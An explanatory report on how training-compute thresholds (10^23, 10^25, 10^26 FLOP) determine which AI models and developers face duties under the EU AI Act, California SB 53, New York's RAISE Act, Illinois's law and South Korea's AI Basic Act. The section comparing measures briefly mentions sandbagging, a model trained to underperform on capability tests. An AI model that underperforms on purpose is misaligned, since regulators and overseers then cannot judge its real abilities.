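# How Threshold Definitions Determine Which AI Models Face Regulatory Obligations

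## What is a regulatory threshold, and what changes when a model crosses one?

A regulatory threshold is a cut-off, numerical or descriptive, above which a legal obligation applies. In AI law, the usual threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations takes on additional duties. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26.

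Two models from early 2024 fall on either side of the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, took about 1.1 × 10^25. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. The Mistral Large figure is rough because Epoch estimated it from the training cost.

If both companies put these models on the European market today, each would have to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists these duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Mistral, whose model is above the threshold, would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks, under Article 52 as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it.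 *Article 55* would require it to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. An open-source licence would help Meta but not Mistral, because developers that publish a model freely, weights included, are exempt from the two documentation duties only if the model is below the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

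The two models differ by less than a factor of two in training compute, and nobody has to test either of them to decide which duties apply.

### Counting the operations

Both are foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computation to produce and can power many applications. The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047. One chapter covers scoping, which is how a government decides who must comply with what.

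A foundation model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that the developer's software adjusts during training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical account of the Llama 3 family, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the software has the model predict the next word across a very large body of text and corrects the parameters when the predictions are wrong. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific dataset. Developers fine-tune their own models during post-training, and other companies fine-tune models they have obtained elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these other companies become "providers" under EU law only in exceptional cases.

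Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. AI laws set their thresholds by total operations, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year can reach the same threshold as a fast one running for a month.

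Developers seldom publish their totals, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text behind it can estimate one:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split the training text. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this formula the standard approximation. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model produces its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

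Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's, so the model falls into the EU's stricter category but does not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

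For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, *N* in the formula is the number of active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is about 9.7 × 10^24, just under the European line. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is above California's line as well. The calculation covers only pre-training, but the EU also counts later training and the generation of synthetic data. About 3% more compute would put V4-Pro over the European line. DeepSeek may well have used that much in post-training, which involved training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then merging them into one.

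### What the number stands in for

The EU created its stricter category of models to address systemic risk. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. No one can measure this risk directly, so legislators use training compute as a proxy, because it can be measured and they expect it to rise and fall with the risk.

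Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. They see two weaknesses in any such rule. Most risks increase gradually, but a threshold separates models at a single point, which is how Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large end up with different duties. A threshold also directs attention to whatever regulators can measure, even if that captures only part of the risk. The measured quantity can also become a less accurate proxy over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives the example of pre-training compute, because developers now get more of their improvement from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when the model runs.

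An imperfect proxy produces two kinds of error. Under-inclusion means missing models that the law was meant to reach. Over-inclusion means catching models that it was not. An invented population of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous and 90 harmless, shows how the errors are connected. Suppose that dangerous models are more common at higher levels of training compute, though a few turn up lower down:

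| Line drawn at | Models above the line | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 1 | 31 |

Lowering the threshold reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better proxy could reduce both at once. Choosing the threshold with the fewest total errors doesn't help either, because that threshold, 10^26, makes nine errors and misses eight of the ten dangerous models.

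The choice of threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with catching a harmless model. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 prevents four misses but catches eight more harmless models, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than twice as bad as a needless catch. Lowering it again to 10^24 prevents three more misses but catches another 22 harmless models, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than seven times as bad.

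For real models, only the column that counts models above the line has anything close to data behind it, because the other columns require someone to judge which models are dangerous. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that its researchers thought were below but could not confidently rule out. It gives estimates above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and labels the second estimate speculative. Under-inclusion may be a real problem at 10^26. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year fell below that figure.

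### Scrutiny and prohibition

When a threshold covers a harmless model, the harm depends on what crossing it triggers. A notification requirement takes up some of the developer's staff time, while a ban takes the model away from everyone who would have used it. One would therefore expect thresholds that trigger a ban to be much higher than those that trigger scrutiny.

Proposals for international treaties follow this pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which a treaty would prohibit training, from "regulated" ones, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. Three of the proposals in the survey base both thresholds on total training compute, and in all three the ban begins at 100 times the regulated level. But the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre would ban training above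 10^27 FLOP, while one by Scher would ban it above 10^24. Scher's ban would have prohibited training Llama 3 70B, a model small enough to avoid the EU's stricter category.

Crossing the EU or California threshold triggers scrutiny, but the developer may keep training and selling its model if it meets the extra duties.

### Rules and standards

All the cut-offs so far have been bright-line rules, such as "no faster than 50 kilometres an hour", which anyone with the right number can apply. Laws can also use a descriptive standard, such as "at a speed reasonable for the conditions", which someone has to interpret.

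The AI Act contains both a standard and a rule. Under the standard, in the text of activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the stricter category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks. A developer could dispute that judgment for years, so the Act adds a rule that presumes a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes a threshold. The Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision, including after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the standard describes. This decision, called designation, lets the Commission cover dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

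Rules let developers know in advance which models will be covered, but also exactly how to stay below the threshold. A company that wants to avoid the EU's extra duties can plan a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Standards are harder to avoid in this way, but they are less predictable. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems performing no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A developer planning a model cannot be sure it will meet that definition, and a model that meets it in January may no longer do so by December because competitors have moved ahead.

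### Choosing what to measure

A threshold can also apply to the company instead of the model. Bommasani and colleagues sort the options into four groups: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to make the model, such as training compute; properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities; and the model's impact, such as its number of users. By default, they advise matching the measure to the purpose of the law. For example, a legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt firms with few staff or little revenue, while one that worries about cyberattacks should look at models' scores on tests of hacking ability.

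The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, cautions against general company-size thresholds for AI. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount at the time. A size threshold would also cover a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI. SB 53, which California enacted later that year, combines compute and company size. It covers developers based on training compute and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

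Bommasani and colleagues highlight three practical limits on matching a threshold's measure to its purpose. The first is timing, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but has test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. A law cannot sensibly require a company to select training data carefully if the company learns it is covered a year after using the data. The second is whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, which they often do not for tests of dangerous abilities. The third is whether outsiders can check the answer. New York City's law on automated hiring tools let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them, and hardly any published what the law required, which researchers called "null compliance". Training compute is only moderately easy to check, since doing so may require access to records of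 the chips a developer used.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should not be the only test, and that legislators who use it should treat it as an easily applied first filter to pick out models for a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same view. The closer look can release a harmless model that the filter caught, after some delay and paperwork, but it can't catch a dangerous model that the filter missed, because nobody examines that model. This is a reason to set the threshold lower for a first filter than for a final test, and to keep a power like the EU's to designate models that still fall below it.

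## Which AI models do current laws cover?

Five enacted laws use training compute to determine which general-purpose models, or which of their developers, are subject to extra duties. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU uses two thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The other four laws use 10^26 FLOP but combine it with different additional tests, so compute alone doesn't determine a developer's duties under them.

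### The European Union: two tiers of model

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is, and general-purpose models according to what they can do. The rules for models have applied since August 2025. The last rules for high-risk systems will start in August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set the lower threshold for models. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, such a model would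 reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The 10^23 figure is only an indicator. A model above it might still fall outside the category if it lacks generality, for example if it only transcribes speech. A model below it can fall inside if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

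The upper threshold, the 10^25 presumption, is in the Act itself. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with delays in implementing it, but the threshold is unchanged in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so an unsuccessful challenge does not delay them.

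The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A company places a model on the market if it offers the model through a download, a cloud service or an app. Using a model only inside the company also counts if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

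Fines apply to intentional or negligent breaches, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less.

### California: compute first, then revenue

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the full text). Because the definition includes integer operations, a developer can't avoid it by switching to chips that calculate in whole numbers. The total includes operations from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

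A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory could raise billions and spend them on a training run without becoming a large frontier developer.

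The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

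Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has four main duties:

- It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- It must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models.
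- It must not silence or punish the employees who work on these risks for reporting dangers or violations.

The transparency report can be very short. It must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. SB 53 does not require a frontier developer below the revenue line to find out, or tell the public, whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

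Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it responds to the results, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

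Large developers mostly decide for themselves what their frameworks require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that because the companies have much of the technical expertise, the law has them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while the state checks their claims.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if one of them fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. A smaller frontier developer that ignores the deadline for reporting incidents also breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them.

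The legislature says in the law's opening findings that it spared smaller firms to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It also concedes that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which may require new legislation. Avoiding that burden is a better reason for the compute threshold than for the revenue threshold, because a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is not obviously behind the frontier, even if it has hardly any customers. The California Department of Technology must review all three definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

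### New York and Illinois: the same definitions, with additions

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says they align the act with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a revenue test replaced a compute-based one, and that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

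The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, uses nearly the same definitions as California. The thresholds are more than 10^26 operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue for a large developer. The definitions apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

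The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as it appears in the state's legal code, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature. The maximum penalty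 for other violations by large developers is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The act has no whistleblower section, and this version gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two numerical thresholds as California and New York, has New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement, and includes whistleblower protections like California's. Its main addition is an annual audit. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the law's transparency and framework requirements, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer and auditor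 may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings.

The framework and audit duties in Illinois's frontier AI law start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also reports that the signed law delays the audit until 2028.

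AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three laws as a common approach built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models are unlikely to stay out of all three states.

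### South Korea: compute is not enough

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which contains the detailed rules, took effect on 22 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Korean law firm, says the act's safety duty applies to systems that meet three conditions: cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, use of cutting-edge AI technology, and likely widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. An earlier draft of the decree, described in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, also combined 10^26 FLOP with further criteria, but left the Minister of Science and ICT to set them.

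A provider whose system meets all three conditions must send the minister the results of its work to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and show that it has set up a risk-management system. The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life. Shin & Kim list no fine for breaching the compute-based duty, but they list fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for breaching other duties.

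Much of the act applies regardless of compute. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label what it produces, with some exceptions. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as recruitment and loan screening, have separate safety duties. A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of at least $662 million in the previous year, AI revenue of at least $6.6 million, or an average of at least one million daily users in Korea. The dollar figures are conversions by the US International Trade Administration.

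The table lists the compute-based rules in all five laws. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Measure | Number | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute and type of output | More than 10^23 (indicator) | Providers placing a model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
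| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute, or designation | More than 10^25 (presumption) | The same providers | The duties above, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | The same |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Training compute | More than 10^26 | Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model | Short transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | No civil penalty |
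| California SB 53, large | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 and $500 million | Large frontier developers | The duties above, plus a safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Training compute, then revenue | The same two numbers | The same two tiers | Similar to California's, with 72-hour incident reports and no whistleblower section; disclosure statement if large | $1 million, then $3 million; large only |
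| Illinois act, from 2027 | Training compute, then revenue | The same two numbers | The same two tiers | Similar to California's, with 72-hour incident reports; disclosure statement and, from 2028, framework and annual audit if large | $1 million, then $3 million; large only |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training compute, technology and likely impact | At least 10^26, plus the other two conditions | AI service providers | Risk assessment and mitigation, reported to the ministry | None listed by Shin & Kim |

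### Three models under five laws

Suppose that a large company releases a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, in the EU, South Korea and the three American states in 2027. In the EU, the company has the full set of duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model isn't among the most capable. In the three states, the model is not a frontier model. A company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the three state laws, even if its revenue is $100 billion, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed the compute test. The model is also below South Korea's compute threshold, but the company would still have to label the model's output.

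A leading laboratory's model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP gets almost the same treatment. It is well above the EU's upper threshold but just below those in the other laws. The laboratory is probably a large frontier developer because of a bigger model, and so already has a framework and files reports. But those duties cover its *frontier models*, and this isn't one. The laboratory could release this model in California without a transparency report, and if the model caused a serious incident, the state would encourage but not require a report.

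SB 53's whistleblower provisions do cover the 8 × 10^25 model, because they refer to catastrophic risk from a "foundation model" and set no compute threshold. An employee responsible for managing such risks could warn the attorney general about the model and have legal protection. However, the provisions bind only frontier developers, so employees of the large company in the first case would have this protection only if the company had also trained a model above 10^26. The Illinois version refers to frontier models, so it doesn't cover the smaller model.

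This case is plausible, since Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26. A laboratory in this position also has to track the model's total training compute after release, because adding slightly more than 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would make it a frontier model under all three state laws.

A start-up with $50 million in revenue used its investors' money to train the third model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU has no revenue test, so the start-up has the same duties as the largest companies. Its maximum fine is €15 million, about a third of its annual revenue, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover ($1.5 million). In California, New York and Illinois, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but it needs no framework, disclosure statement or audit, and none of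 the three laws lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty if it fails to report.

In South Korea, the start-up meets the compute condition, so the outcome depends on the other two conditions. It could argue that a product with few users is unlikely to have widespread effects. If its $50 million in revenue comes from AI services and it has no office in the country, it would need a local representative, because that revenue is well above the $6.6 million threshold.

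The start-up's legal status in the American states could change without any change to its model. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. A takeover could have the same effect sooner, because the buyer would be an affiliate and its revenue would be added to the start-up's.

The laws cover different models partly because the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the others, and partly because each law uses its threshold differently. In the EU, passing 10^25 is normally enough to put a model in the stricter category, but the Commission can also designate smaller models. In the three states, passing 10^26 is both necessary and sufficient for the basic duties, while the heavier duties also have a revenue condition. The state laws give developers no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless, and give officials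 no power to designate one below it. In South Korea, a model must pass 10^26 and also meet other conditions. Lowering the Korean threshold to 10^25 would therefore add fewer models than the same change in California, because some models between the two thresholds would fail those other conditions.

### How many models are above the lines

The best public counts are still from mid-2025, when Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's upper threshold, and two above 10^26. The totals must be higher by now, but too many models have been released in the year and a half since to extrapolate from those figures with any confidence, especially at 10^26.

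Sources disagreed on whether any model met the 10^26 standard in South Korea's draft decree. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or abroad did, although Epoch had already estimated that xAI's Grok-3 exceeded it. By January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* described the rule as covering a very limited set of advanced models.

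Such disagreements are possible because most of the figures are estimates. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch's researchers can use the 6 × *N* × *D* formula. When it doesn't, they can work from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A hypothetical cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 60 days at full speed. At 30% utilisation the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, below California's threshold of 10^26, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10^26, above the threshold. An outsider could therefore know the number of chips and the exact dates of the run and still not know whether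 California's law covers the model.

When the hardware is also secret, Epoch relies on weaker evidence, such as the cost of training or how the model's test scores compare with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. An error that large hardly matters for a model at 10^24 FLOP, but it does for one near a threshold.

From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will name companies, not models, and will leave out frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The transparency reports that the three states require don't have to include training compute. The EU's technical documentation includes it, but providers give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request and don't have to publish it.

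## Why do laws count training computation, and how is it counted?

Laws count training compute because developers know the total before they start training, and because models trained with more of it are usually more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the case for it soon after the United States and the EU adopted the first two thresholds. The paper defends compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, but not as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

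### The case for compute

The argument for counting training compute begins with scaling laws, which are statistical patterns linking the compute used to train a model to its loss. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text, and it falls fairly predictably as compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models are likely to be riskier, because they give more help to people who misuse them and because more users come to depend on them.

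Compute is therefore three steps away from risk, and each step makes it a somewhat less accurate measure. A model's loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears abruptly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

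Training compute also has practical advantages. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so they work out the total compute in advance. A law can therefore require them to tighten security before there is a model to steal. The calculation costs almost nothing. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary technical progress, not evasion.

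They add that a cloud company can check a customer's figures from its records of chip use, without seeing the model or the training data. They also note that ten times the compute costs roughly ten times as much, so a high threshold spares start-ups and university groups that could not afford to reach it.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) doubt that regulators can verify compute comprehensively without new laws or international agreements. Their report for the European Commission's research service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, lists Heim as an author too. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies, and those companies may refuse to protect their customers' confidentiality. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the computation a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold spares fewer small developers over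 time.

Because compute is such a rough guide, Heim and Koessler would attach only fairly light and reversible duties to it, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A developer might have to take some precautions, such as protecting the model's weights, as soon as it passed the threshold, but it could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. They think the AI Act mostly fits this design because a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

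### How other measures compare

Heim and Koessler rate eleven possible measures in what they call a first-pass ranking. The first four rows below give their ratings. They did not rate training cost or revenue, so this report applies their criteria to those measures in the last two rows.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check it | Tracks the developer's spending |
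|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Benchmark scores and other capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Training cost | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes | Medium | High |
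| Company revenue | Low | High | Medium | Yes | High | Low to medium |

Parameters are as easy to count as operations, but their number doesn't reflect how long the developer trained the model. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model in the annex has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover only the first model, although the second took over 70% more compute to train. Developers can also change the number of parameters without changing capability much, for example by pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little.

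Training cost follows compute closely, but two developers may pay very different amounts for identical runs, depending on whether they own their chips, rent them or have negotiated a discount. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have dealt with this by pricing the compute at average cloud rates, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Revenue appears in a company's accounts, but it describes the company rather than the model. It is more useful for deciding which developers can afford heavier duties after another test has identified them, which is how SB 53 uses it.

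Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. But besides the problems of timing and disputed methods, their scores are easier to manipulate than an operation count. A company could choose tests that its model fails, or train the model to do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Even without manipulation, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a differently worded prompt may reveal it.

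The number of users matters for accidents and, to some extent, for misuse, since both become more likely as more people use a model, but it doesn't measure the risk from a model stolen before release. When the Commission considers designating a model under the AI Act, one factor is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

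Compute is only average at tracking risk, and capability tests do better. But compute is the best first filter because it can be applied early and at low cost to models that nobody has examined yet. Parameter count would be the closest substitute. These ratings are judgments, however, and the "high" for outside checking seems generous given the doubts of Erben and colleagues. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to need combinations of measures if compute becomes a worse guide. They suggest pairing it with capability tests to find the most capable models, or with user numbers to find the most widely used.

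### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first computation threshold to take effect. It required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". They had to disclose current and planned training, the measures protecting the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed later that year, uses the same threshold, also expressed in "integer or floating-point operations".

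The order targeted future models. In July 2024, nine months after Biden signed it, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Heim and Koessler describe this as a threshold above the frontier, which gives a government its first look at each new generation of models while leaving existing ones alone. Such a threshold makes sense if officials believe no current model is dangerous enough to need oversight, even after fine-tuning and other improvements.

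For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23. Specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so hardly any would have come near 10^26. By mid-2024, researchers estimated that one model had passed the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suited this field, because scaling laws for biological models were poorly established, data quality seemed to matter more than in language models, and a great many laboratories could afford a training run at the 10^23 threshold.

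The EU's AI Act was originally designed around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them, with no separate rules for general-purpose models, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. When ChatGPT and similar products arrived during the negotiations, legislators added a second set of rules that relied on a training compute threshold. Parliament and the Council reached agreement in December 2023.

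Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose 10^25 to cover the most advanced models of the time. The models above that threshold in mid-2024 fit this explanation. Inflection-2's developer had reported passing it, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it. The EU's rules therefore covered models that people were already using, while the American order would not apply until the next generation.

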